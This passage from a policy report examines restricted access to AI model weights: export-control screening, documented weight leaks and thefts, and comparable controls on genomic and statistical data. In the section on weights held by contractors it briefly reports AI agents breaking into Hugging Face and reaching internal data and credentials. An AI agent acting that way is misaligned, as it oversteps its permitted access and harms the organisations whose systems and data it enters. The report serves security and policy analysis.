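The exemption for fundamental research is narrower than many academics assume. Under § 734.8, it covers technology that arises from research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, provided they intend to publish it and have not accepted restrictions on doing so for proprietary or national security reasons. It doesn't cover controlled technology they receive to do the research. The professor's paper about the model would therefore be exempt, but the weights she downloaded from the vetted tier would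 not. A fine-tuned version is harder to classify. It might be exempt if she meant to release it to everyone, but not if the hub prohibited holders from sharing derivatives. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* advises researchers that the answer depends on the regulations involved and the circumstances.

A university could ask the hub for a restricted model's classification and then check whether that classification requires a licence for a particular foreign student. Barring all foreign students from restricted models as a precaution would exclude far more people than the law requires and might well break rules against discrimination.

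### How screening works and fails

**Self-declared country.** A country menu on an access form is free to add and gives the author a record of the user's statement, which may be useful in a dispute, but anyone can choose a different country. The menu also doesn't distinguish between location, citizenship and employer, which the law treats separately. An Iranian citizen with permanent residence in Canada could reasonably choose either country. An author who rejects everyone who chooses "Iran" would turn this person away for giving their citizenship but not for giving their residence.

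A site can use a connection's network address to estimate where it comes from, and block some places. A virtual private network, which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere, gets around this in minutes. So does a rented server abroad, which many researchers use for large downloads anyway. The block also stops travellers and aid workers, and misses a sanctioned person living in a permitted country. It can't detect nationality, which the June directive concerned. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls for assessing users' nationality.

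In 2019, US sanctions led the code-hosting site GitHub to restrict private repositories for users it believed were in Iran, Syria and Crimea, though public repositories stayed available. Some people complained that it had flagged them although they lived elsewhere. GitHub restored full service in Iran in 2021 after obtaining a licence from OFAC, so a host can sometimes ask for permission instead of refusing a whole country.

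**List matching.** Software compares an applicant's name and employer with the government's lists. Names transliterated from Chinese, Arabic or Russian have several spellings, so exact matching misses real cases, while loose matching flags many people who share a common name. If loose matching wrongly flagged 1% of the 100,000 applicants in the earlier illustration, staff would have to clear about 1,000 honest people by hand, most of them probably from a few language groups. A host could avoid that work by rejecting every match automatically, but those honest applicants would then be denied access. Matching also misses an unlisted company that a listed person half owns, and a researcher who leaves out a second post at a listed institute. Because the lists change, a host should check again before each new download.

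Meta's licences for some of its models that handle images, including Llama 4, withhold rights from people living in the European Union and companies based there. Tencent's licences for some Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. These licences don't technically block downloads, so they only keep the models from people who obey them, such as a hospital in Lyon with a legal department. A regional exclusion may also have an unintended effect under the EAR. If users may not pass the weights on to Europeans, the licence arguably restricts further dissemination, and the weights may no longer count as published.

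Outsiders can rarely tell which of these checks, if any, led to a refusal. The applicant hallowheart, who gave a Harbin Institute of Technology affiliation, wanted Meta's SAM 3 or 3.1 for non-commercial research on robots handling objects. The public request shows the rejection but gives no reason, so it isn't evidence that country screening or any other check caused it. An applicant whom a name matcher has confused with someone else can correct the mistake only if the host tells them which check they failed.

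### Chinese and European rules

China has proposed controlling weights before their developers publish them. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry issued a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of export prohibitions and restrictions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters would need a licence for the weights and core technology of a large model that meets any one of three thresholds:

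- at least 10²⁶ training operations, the figure that the US rule used;
- at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, the number of weights);
- a place in the global top ten on overall performance, a specialised ability, usage or several other measures.

ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that compute. Four had more than 2 trillion parameters. A developer could stay under the second threshold by making its model slightly smaller. The third is the most open to interpretation because the draft names no ranking body and existing rankings disagree.

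The draft doesn't cover weights that are already public, which gives developers a reason to release large models before the rules become final. An interim duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports the ministry as saying that access through websites, apps and APIs would remain outside the restrictions. The consultation ran until 15 November, and the rules were still a draft when both articles appeared in October.

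The Chinese draft would require a licence to release weights but leave hosted access unrestricted. In the United States, the June directive restricted hosted access, while regulations did not restrict published weights. Under the Chinese draft, a Chinese developer would presumably need a licence to send a covered model to one vetted laboratory in Kenya, just as it would for a public release. A US hub could still pass on whatever it lawfully received, but it might receive fewer of the strongest Chinese models.

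The European Union regulates the developers of general-purpose models but does not decide who may download them. *Beyond the Binary* describes the EU's voluntary code of practice, under which developers of open-weight models should concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to later users. A hub operating in Europe must still comply with EU sanctions. The EU's export rules for dual-use technology exempt anything in the "public domain", defined as technology available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The American exclusion uses almost the same words, so a vetted tier in the EU would raise much the same question as one in the United States.

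## Whether restricted model weights have stayed contained

Once a host has approved an applicant and cleared the transfer under export law, it sends the weights and loses control of them. Shevlane and Solaiman both expected weights shared this way to spread. Some have leaked within days. Others have no well-known leak, but that is much weaker evidence of containment than it seems.

### Four ways a restriction fails

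1. A holder passes the file on, deliberately or through carelessness. A host can discourage this with a contract, and with a hidden mark that ties each copy to the person who received it.
2. A thief takes the file from a holder, the developer or a company that stores it. Contracts don't deter thieves, so the outcome depends on how well each of these protects its computers.
3. Someone re-uploads a file that has already escaped. This person may never have dealt with the host, which can only ask websites to remove copies one at a time.
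4. Other developers build an equivalent model from published research and their own data. The restricted file stays where it was.

Restricted weights leak when someone passes them on, steals them or re-uploads them. A competitor building an equivalent model does not count as a leak, and stricter vetting would not prevent it, though it might prevent the next leak.

### How LLaMA got out

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta said it aimed to help researchers who lacked large amounts of infrastructure (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). It attached a non-commercial licence and said it would grant access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories (Meta, 2023).

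On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests for access to LLaMA, someone uploaded a torrent of the model's files to the anonymous message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Within days it had spread to other AI communities. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that one person asked Meta to add the torrent link to its GitHub page.

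None of the press accounts identifies the leaker. The most likely source is an approved researcher, since nobody else was supposed to have the files, but a colleague or someone who obtained a download link could also have leaked them. The developer Shawn Presser, whose GitHub account is shawwn, told The Verge that he had downloaded LLaMA from Facebook, not from 4chan. If he wasn't an approved user, the weights also leaked directly from Meta's servers.

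A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. The company also told reporters that the leak would not end its open research (Fortune, 2023). Meta then sent GitHub takedown notices under US copyright law for pages that helped people get the files, including Presser's download script.

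After that, the weights spread mostly through re-uploads. Volunteers converted them into the format that popular software expected, and a group called decapoda-research posted converted copies on Hugging Face, where anyone could load them without Meta's approval. A free program called llama.cpp, which appeared a week after the torrent, let people run the smallest version on a laptop. That version has 7 billion weights and takes up about 3.5 gigabytes at half a byte per weight.

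Some researchers still followed the licence. The team that made Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA, at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, so users needed the original as well. This did not stop anyone who had the torrent from using Vicuna. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still relatively closed to the general public but available to every malicious user who looked for it.

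### The senators' letter and Llama 2

Three months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks because they thought Meta should have known that the model would spread, given how little protection it had. They accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and that such models stop a few companies from dominating AI, but they complained that Meta appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment.

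They asked Meta, among other things:

- how many researchers it had approved, and by what criteria;
- what it had done to keep approved copies from spreading;
- whether it had sent takedown notices or tracked how people used the model;
- whether it had considered an API or a controlled environment instead of a download;
- whether it had guidelines for withholding a model because of its capability or size.

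The last of these amounts to asking whether Meta had capability tiers. Answers to the first would have been the most useful for anyone designing access controls, because press accounts of the leak don't give the number of approved researchers. Without that number, nobody can say whether LLaMA leaked because thousands of people had the weights or even though only a few dozen did.

The letter also listed early misuse. Users had used LLaMA to build Tinder profiles and automate conversations, and the model would write a message impersonating a son who needed money, which ChatGPT refused to do. These harms are real but far less severe than the catastrophes that a vetted tier is supposed to prevent. The model was probably too weak for anything worse, so the episode is good evidence of how fast weights can spread but offers little evidence of what happens when a dangerous model's weights do.

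In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, and said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first model. Applicants still filled in a form, but researchers no longer had to show that their work was suitable. Meta therefore loosened access after the leak, though the leak may not have been the cause. Meta had favoured openness from the start, and the senators noted that its chief AI scientist considered open models important to its commercial success.

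### AlphaFold 3

It is much harder to tell whether the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules that attach to them, have leaked. Google DeepMind announced the model in May 2024 but let scientists use it only through a website. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) describes the limits: ten predictions a day (later twenty), non-commercial work only, and no predictions for proteins combined with potential drugs. The company restricted access for commercial reasons, because its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs. On 11 November 2024, Google DeepMind published the code and began releasing the weights on request.

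To request the AlphaFold 3 weights, applicants fill in a Google DeepMind form with their name, country, organisational email address and employer. They also link to the employer's website or, if there is none, to a LinkedIn page or company listing. Google aims to answer in two to three business days and can refuse anyone at its discretion. Successful applicants may not publish the weights or share them outside their organisation. They also may not use the weights for commercial work or train a similar model on their output.

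Google also puts a unique identifier in each file and keeps time-stamped records of who downloaded it. If a copy turned up in public with its identifier intact, Google could trace it to one request, which gives holders a reason to be careful. But the identifier can't block a leak, and its value depends on how hard it is to remove. Two holders could probably locate it by comparing their files, unless it is hidden from a simple comparison.

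It is not publicly known whether unauthorised copies exist. A scientist who took the file to a new job at a drug company, or a professor who sent it to a collaborator at another university, would breach the terms without leaving any public trace. Holders may share the file within their own organisation, so more people can access a copy than there are approved requests, particularly where a university keeps it on a shared computing cluster.

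There are still reasons to expect fewer public leaks than with LLaMA. Most academics who want AlphaFold 3 can get it free within days, so they have little use for a pirated copy. The people Google excludes are mainly in industry, where a company that used stolen weights to develop a drug would risk a lawsuit over a very valuable product. The model also has no obvious appeal to hobbyists. None of this would deter someone who wanted to misuse a biological model and didn't care about lawsuits.

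Other developers could build similar models without AlphaFold 3's weights because Google DeepMind had described the method in detail in its paper and much of the training data was public. Baidu and ByteDance in China and Chai Discovery in the United States had all announced their own versions by the time the weights became available. Researchers at MIT released another, Boltz-1, later in November 2024, with weights and code under a licence that allows commercial use. Its developers reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's, though this can differ by type of molecule. Companies that Google DeepMind had shut out therefore had a usable alternative about six months after the May announcement, without a leak.

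For safety purposes, a model is equivalent to a restricted one only if it matches the ability that led to the restriction. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, says that K3 trails the best closed models overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If Moonshot is right, restricting those two models because of that skill would now achieve very little, though restricting them because of their knowledge of biology might still be worthwhile.

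### Stable Diffusion, Mistral and OPT-175B

Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called LLaMA the first proprietary AI model from a major technology company to leak to the public. Models from smaller companies had already leaked. Stability AI began giving researchers the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion on 10 August 2022, and copies appeared on 4chan before the company released them publicly on 22 August. Solaiman put the time to the leak at 12 days, but that is the full interval between the two releases, so the leak probably happened sooner. It had little effect because the public release followed within two weeks.

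In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that had just started selling its own image generator, and took the weights, which then circulated by torrent. NovelAI had not given the model to outside researchers, so vetting researchers would not have prevented the theft. Hobbyists merged the stolen model with others, and the merged models spread under new names.

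In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a compressed language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tried it suspected that it came from the French AI company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this within days. He said that an overenthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked a watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had distributed quite freely. This is the clearest documented case of a holder passing on a model file, because the developer itself explained how the leak happened. Mensch asked the uploader to consider crediting Mistral and did not publicly demand that the file be removed. Users soon converted the compressed copy into a form that they could fine-tune.

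The miqu leak involved a customer's employee, not the customer as an institution. A vetted tier has the same weakness, because a university can sign a contract in good faith and still employ someone who leaks the model because they think everyone should have it.

OPT-175B, which Meta released in May 2022, is the best-known apparent success. Meta published the smaller OPT models openly but gave the largest only to approved researchers in academia, government, civil society and industry, much the same groups it later approved for LLaMA. No leak of OPT-175B became news on the scale of LLaMA's, although Meta released both under similar rules less than a year apart.

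Differences in demand probably explain more of this than differences in vetting. At two bytes per weight, OPT-175B takes up 350 gigabytes, and Meta's own software spread it across 16 data-centre processors, so almost nobody could have run a leaked copy at home. BLOOM, an openly released model of almost the same size, came out two months later, so anyone with the necessary hardware could then legally download something similar.

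### Weights on other companies' computers

Fireworks AI, a US company that trains and runs models for more than 10,000 customers, lost control of some of their data in October 2026. The case shows what can happen to private weights on a contractor's machines, although the customers had not offered these models to vetted researchers.

*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that on 6 October, attackers used stolen internal credentials to reach secrets, such as passwords and access keys, that a small number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs. Fireworks published its first notice on 9 October, when it had found no sign that model data had leaked. On 23 October, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and the next day they used that access to run an unauthorised job on Fireworks' development systems. On 9 November, the company disclosed that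 intruders had reached billing records, parts of datasets and a few customers' unfinished weights.

Accounts differ on which intrusion exposed the weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg, attributes the exposure of "incomplete models" to the early-October breach. It is also unclear whether the attackers kept the weights, since Clubic reports only that they viewed them. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a well-known criminal group motivated by money. Fireworks linked the attacks to a wider trade in stolen access to AI models, in which criminals resell computing time billed to the victim.

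The weights were therefore probably not the intruders' target. Still, the disclosure that intruders had reached them came 31 days after the first notice, so a survey of leaks in mid-October would have counted those customers' models as contained. After the disclosure, Fireworks temporarily closed some of its self-service tools for uploading and downloading datasets, and moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment.

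Weights can also be stolen from the hubs that host them. In 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz showed that they could reach other customers' private models on Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core by uploading a malicious model and breaking out of its container, a software partition meant to keep customers apart, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). The companies fixed the flaws after Wiz reported them, but criminals who found them first could have taken private weights without dealing with any holder.

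A stolen access token may be an easier way to get restricted weights, because it opens any gated model its owner is approved to access. In late 2023, the security company Lasso found more than 1,600 Hugging Face tokens exposed on the hub and on GitHub. The following year, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder might have obtained tokens from Spaces, its service for hosting demonstrations, as SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* reported. The company revoked the affected tokens. A thief using a valid token looks the same as its owner in the download records.

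After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. It didn't establish whether anyone had copied private models, and the company was still assessing the effect on customers' data.

### The cases side by side

In this table, "holders" means people or institutions outside the developer who have an authorised copy of the weights. For Fireworks, it means the customers whose weights the company stored.

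| Case | Holders | Time to leak | Route | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Unknown | Under 12 days | Probably a holder | Small, because the public release followed at once |
| NovelAI, 2022 | None | Days after launch | Theft | Many derivatives by hobbyists |
| OPT-175B, 2022 | Unknown | No well-known leak | None known | BLOOM offered a public model of similar size within about two months |
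| LLaMA, 2023 | Unknown | 7 days | Probably a holder, then re-uploads | Global spread, takedown notices, a Senate inquiry |
| Mistral's miqu, 2024 | Unknown | At most a few months | A customer's employee | Mistral tolerated the copies |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Competitors built similar models |
| Fireworks customers, 2026 | "A few" | Within weeks of the first intrusion | Theft from a contractor | Unknown whether the attackers kept the weights |

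The holders column is the most disappointing because no developer that shared weights selectively has a well-known public count of recipients. These cases therefore can't supply a leak rate per holder, which any estimate of a larger programme would need.

### Why the known cases mislead

Four of the seven rows describe a public leak, but this doesn't show that restricted weights usually escape, because leaks are more likely to be reported. A torrent on 4chan attracts more news coverage than a laboratory that downloads a model, writes a paper and deletes the file.

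Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Let *p* be the share of restricted releases that leak, *a* the chance that a leak becomes publicly known, and *b* the chance that someone writes about a release that stayed contained. Among the releases that people hear about, the share that leaked is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose 10% of releases leak, 80% of leaks become known, and 5% of contained releases attract any comment. Then leaks make up 64% of the known cases, more than six times the true rate. But if only 20% of leaks become known, and 5% of contained releases still attract comment, the same 64% would mean that about 31% of releases leak. The known cases alone don't show which situation is real, because they don't show how many leaks stay hidden.

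Popularity adds a second distortion. LLaMA was unusually good for its size, cheap to run and famous within a week, and thousands of people who had no chance of approval wanted it. Most gated models are not like this. Few people would bother to leak a specialised model for predicting crop disease, and few would notice if somebody did. An average over all restricted releases would therefore understate the risk for a famous model, while the cases in the table overstate it for an obscure one.

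A dangerous model, such as a biological design tool, may interest only a few hundred people, so the risk of a public torrent seems low. But anyone who wanted it for an attack would have good reason to keep a stolen copy secret. Most known leakers wanted an audience, and their leaks became known because they got one. The table contains hardly any evidence about private copying, which is what a vetted tier most needs to prevent.

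There is also no public record of a release that used the full vetting described earlier. Meta's LLaMA review and Google DeepMind's form are closer to a check on affiliation, and Mistral was dealing with customers. Full vetting would probably reduce careless leaks and might do little about a determined insider, but neither prediction can be checked without such a record.

A better estimate would start with a list of restricted releases, drawn up before anyone knew which had leaked, such as every model on a hub that required manual approval on a given date. Investigators could then search for copies elsewhere. *LibreAGI* (2026), a Korean forum article about a members-only torrent archive of open models, shows that part of this is feasible. It compared all 33 entries in the archive's public catalogue with the originals on Hugging Face and found that every file matched in size and checksum.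 None of the 30 source repositories was gated, so the catalogue shows no leaked copies of gated models.

A hub could run the same comparison in reverse, starting from the checksums of its restricted files. Like any checksum search, it would miss compressed copies such as miqu, and it would also miss files that people trade privately. LibreAGI admits members only by application or invitation, and a similar group that wanted to share restricted weights could leave them out of its catalogue.

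## How genomics and official statistics control access to data

Developers rarely publish how many researchers have a restricted model, so the known leaks can't show how well vetting works. Organisations that hold genomes, health records and tax data have given approved researchers access for decades, and some keep better records. One of them, the British charity UK Biobank, found its volunteers' data on sale in April 2026 and published a 55-page account of what went wrong.

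### The Five Safes

Many of these organisations plan their controls around the Five Safes, a framework that splits a decision about access into five questions. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) first published it in 2003, with only four headings.

1. Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
2. Safe people: do the researchers know the rules, and will they follow them?
3. Safe settings: does the place where they work prevent unauthorised use?
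4. Safe data: how much could somebody learn about an individual from the data itself?
5. Safe outputs: do the results that leave the setting reveal anything about an individual?

A strong control under one heading can make up for a weak one under another. Anyone may download a published table of averages, because the data is safe enough to need no vetting. Detailed tax records need trained users, a locked-down computer system and a check on every result.

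The vetted-researcher tier for weights checks projects and people. Its only control over the setting is the applicant's promises about storage, and it has no control over outputs because the researcher already has the whole file.

### Three working regimes

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs the regime most like a download gate. Its controlled-access database holds genetic data from many studies. A senior investigator submits a request that describes the research and lists the staff who will use the data, and an official who can bind the institution signs it. A committee of NIH staff checks that the project fits what the participants consented to. Successful applicants can download the files to their institution's computers, which must now meet an NIH security standard. Approval lasts a year, and the investigator must report on the work to renew it. A collaborator at another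 university has to make a separate request.

Two of the better-known breaches of NIH's rules came to light through publications, and someone who copied the files without publishing anything would be much harder to catch. In 2009 the journal *PNAS* retracted a Yale team's paper on the genetics of addiction because the team had published before an embargo on the data expired. In 2022 Cleveland State University dismissed a tenured professor after investigating his use of NIH genetic data, including for research on race and intelligence that went beyond what NIH had approved.

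Researchers never take the data away from the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, a network of more than 30 secure sites that the US Census Bureau runs with universities and other agencies. After an agency approves the project, the researcher passes a background check and swears a lifetime oath of confidentiality. Foreign nationals generally must have lived in the United States for three of the past five years. Researchers work on terminals that store nothing, and staff check the results before releasing them.

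The ONS runs a similar service for researchers accredited under the Digital Economy Act 2017. Applicants need a degree with substantial maths or statistics, or about three years' experience of quantitative research, and must take a course, pass a test and sign a declaration. Accreditation lasts five years, but a panel must approve each project separately. People with less experience can get provisional accreditation and work under a fully accredited colleague. This is a good solution to the earlier problem of a student working under an approved professor, because the student gets their own training, login and legal duties.

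| | NIH genomic data | US research data centers | ONS accredited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Must fit participants' consent | Agency approval; work on census data must also benefit the bureau | Must serve the public good |
| People | Senior investigator, backed by the institution | Background check and oath | Qualifications, course and test |
| Settings | Mostly the institution's own computers | Secure rooms, with some approved remote access | The ONS's secure service |
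| Data | Names removed | Names removed, but very detailed | Names removed, but very detailed |
| Outputs | No routine check | Staff check before release | Staff check before release |
| Usual wait | Weeks | Often many months | Weeks to months |
| Heaviest penalty in the rules | Loss of access | Five years in prison and a $250,000 fine | Two years in prison and a fine |

The waits are approximate and depend on the agency and the data. There is no well-known case of data being sold from either statistical regime, but a sale could have gone unnoticed, just as weights could have leaked without appearing in public.

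### UK Biobank before the breach

UK Biobank recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and has since collected their health records, scans and genomes. Researchers anywhere can apply to use the data for health research in the public interest. UK Biobank (2026), the report of the Oversight Committee that investigated the breach, describes the checks on applicants. An institution needs a track record in health research and must operate from a country that is not under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background and affiliation, and run their name through sanctions-screening software. The institution then signs a non-negotiable three-year contract that prohibits sharing the data and requires the institution to delete it at the end.

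These checks are similar to those a hub would run for vetted-researcher access. Until 2024, approved researchers then downloaded the data with names and other direct identifiers removed, just as they would download weights from a hub. More than 4,000 projects had downloaded the data by mid-2024.

The charity described its approach in terms of the Five Safes, but it interpreted two of them loosely. For safe settings, it relied on a contract that required the institution to keep the data secure, which doesn't prevent anyone from copying a file. For safe outputs, it reviewed researchers' publications, which wouldn't reveal that someone had sold the data.

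In 2021 UK Biobank opened a cloud platform for analysing its data, but researchers could still download most kinds of data. In July 2024 it announced that, with few exceptions, researchers would have to do new work on the platform. By the end of August its contractor had marked all the supplied files as non-downloadable. Existing projects kept the copies they already had.

Researchers still needed to take their results off the platform, and nobody checked whether the results files contained participants' records. In March 2026 the privacy campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that the charity seemed to have no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes.

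### The April listings

On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data was for sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's person-to-person marketplace. Staff found more than 160 listings, from about 100 sellers, that mentioned UK Biobank or similar resources. Most offered freely downloadable summary statistics or help with analysis. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

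The first led to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. Its lead researcher reported that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's login, exported the data and listed it. The third led to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had also used a registered researcher's account. Neither person had been vetted, so reviewing the approved applicants more carefully might not have prevented either case.

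The second case is still unclear. A screenshot in the listing showed identifiers that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The project's leader then obtained a dataset from the seller, but UK Biobank had supplied that dataset to a different project, led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank banned Beijing Chao-Yang and its partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital, while it investigated. Early statements referred to three institutions, but four hospitals had lost access by June.

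UK Biobank could trace the data because it issues different participant identifiers to each project. Google DeepMind similarly puts an identifier in each copy of AlphaFold 3. UK Biobank's identifiers show which project received the data but not who passed it on, so in the second case the charity relied on the institutions' own accounts for the rest.

The amount of data on offer is also uncertain. The National (2026) reported that the minister responsible told Parliament at least one dataset appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. The seller described the data the same way in the first listing. The Oversight Committee mentions only screenshots of part of the data as evidence for that listing, and an extract in the Tongji case.

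UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. Its chief executive, Collins, wrote in *A message to our participants* that the charity had been "advised" of this. But Xianyu doesn't deliver files itself, and some listings mentioned a cloud storage service, so a private transfer might leave no trace on the marketplace. The charity's contractor and the Beijing researcher both obtained at least some records from sellers.

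The exporters had got around the block on downloads by modifying the data first. The platform stopped people from taking out files that UK Biobank had supplied, but it treated files that researchers made from them as research results, which could be taken out. Checksum searches for copies of restricted weights also miss copies that have been modified.

UK Biobank already paid a company to watch the internet and the dark web for its data, and had other checks, but none of them found the listings. An independent risk expert concluded that the charity might never have known about them without the email. UK Biobank has since obtained the platform's logs back to mid-2024, although they may be incomplete. In *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, medConfidential objected that the committee published its report without counting how many users had downloaded data this way.

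### Getting the old copies deleted

The listings concerned data that people had exported from the platform. Far more data was already on researchers' own computers, and the committee's figures show how hard it is to end access to data once researchers have downloaded it.

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Projects that received downloads, 2012 to mid-2024 | More than 4,000 |
| Projects still running with downloaded data, mid-2024 | 3,000 |
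| The same, April 2026 | 1,200 |
| Institutions allowed to download before the August 2024 change | 1,500 |
| Institutions with expired contracts that had not confirmed deletion | 700 |
| Institutions with a valid exemption from the download ban | 200 |
| Institutions that took participants' records off the platform against the rules | Unknown |

The 700 institutions may have deleted everything and ignored the reminders. UK Biobank couldn't tell, even though its contract lets it audit them. The last of the 1,200 projects should finish by April 2027, nearly three years after UK Biobank decided to end downloads.

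Carelessness appears to have exposed data much more often than theft has. Journals commonly require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some uploaded participants' records along with it, mostly to GitHub. Collins wrote to volunteers about these accidents in March, after The Guardian reported on them. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the University of Oxford said that the data had leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year, and that two facts about a participant can be enough to find their record. UK Biobank says it knows of no case in which a researcher or outsider identified a participant without that person's cooperation.

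Model weights are less likely to end up in a code repository by accident, because GitHub rejects very large files, but a small model or a fine-tuning add-on easily could.

### Closing and reopening the platform

UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April at the government's request, ending every analysis in progress, and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them. It initially predicted that access would return in early May, but Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, later announced a phased reopening from September, with six extra months for every project. At first, researchers would not be able to export any results. Later in the year, staff would begin checking results by hand, with limited capacity, and an automated system would follow by early 2027.

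The platform had still not reopened by the end of September. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, the date depended on outside experts vouching for the platform's security, approval from the government bodies that supply health records, and each project and institution meeting all its obligations. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that on 22 October, six months after the closure, Collins announced that an independent security company had confirmed the platform was secure, but UK Biobank was still waiting for the official approvals. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites users to a meeting on 16 December to hear about a "staged reopening", but doesn't give the number of researchers who have regained access.

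Returning users will need two-factor login and will be logged out automatically after 15 minutes of inactivity, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. Like the security keys that OpenAI requires for Daybreak, these measures do little to stop researchers from lending their accounts.

The long closure shows the risk of running a platform without automated output checks. UK Biobank estimated that checking results by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, roughly one for every 350 researchers it had emailed. It had been planning an automated system since 2025 and had already agreed not to put family doctors' records on the platform without one, but it kept the platform open for other data. As a result, the acts of a few people interrupted the work of more than 20,000. By 22 May, only 158 of the roughly 425,000 volunteers the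 charity could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

### Grading pathogen data before anyone trains on it

UK Biobank's rules protect the people in its records. Some biological data poses a different risk, because an AI model could learn from it how to make a pathogen more dangerous. In February 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* a system of Biosecurity Data Levels for such data, with five tiers numbered 0 to 4, similar to laboratory biosafety levels. Most biological data would stay open. Restrictions would increase for new data that links a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads, and only vetted researchers on secure platforms would use the most sensitive data.

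The proposal covers new data because, as with weights, nobody can recall what is already public. Of the regimes in this section, it is the closest to capability-tiered hosting in purpose. It also acts earlier. In the gene-therapy example, a hub would have to notice that fine-tuning on new measurements had made the model more capable. Under data levels, somebody would grade the measurements before the training began. A hub could extend its inheritance rule to match:

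level of model = max(level of parent, level of training data, level measured for the model itself).

This would sometimes be too strict, since a model may learn little from a small restricted dataset. But it would give a hub a reason to restrict an untested model. It also depends on somebody grading the data honestly, and it is still only a proposal.

Data regimes face the converse problem when a researcher wants to take a trained model out of a secure platform. UK Biobank's committee saw a reasonable prospect that people could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. A person can check a table of averages for groups small enough to identify someone, but can't check millions of weights by reading them. In *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, from HDR UK, Britain's national institute for health data, experts call for methods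 of checking outputs that can keep pace with AI training. Until these exist, the safest policy for a secure platform is probably to keep models trained on individual records inside it.

### What doesn't transfer to weights

The Five Safes framework assumes that researchers don't need to take the data away. An epidemiologist who wants to know how much smoking raises the risk of a disease, for example, can leave with a page of results. A host that releases weights hands over the whole model at the start, so it has no output left to check. The framework fits hosted research much better, because the model stays on a controlled platform and only results leave.

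On such a platform, weights would be easier to protect than health records because model files are much larger. After the breach, Collins planned to limit the size of exported files. A hundred yes-or-no facts about each of 500,000 people take up about 6 megabytes, so a limit that allows ordinary charts could also allow those records out. The smallest LLaMA model, compressed to 3.5 gigabytes, is more than 500 times larger. Someone could still smuggle out a model in hundreds of pieces, but this would be fairly easy to notice.

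Data regimes can also make the data itself safer by removing names, rounding small numbers and blurring locations, and the result is still useful for most research. The nearest equivalent for weights is filtering the training data, as described earlier, but if researchers want access to a model to study a dangerous ability, filtering would remove the ability they want to study.

Leaks of health data and model weights also cause harm differently. A leaked health record mainly affects the person it describes, so losing 500 records is much less serious than losing 500,000. Half a weights file is close to useless, but anyone with a complete copy can use everything the model can do against people who had no connection to the research. Rules that tolerate an occasional small breach may be reasonable for health data but much too lax for a dangerous model.

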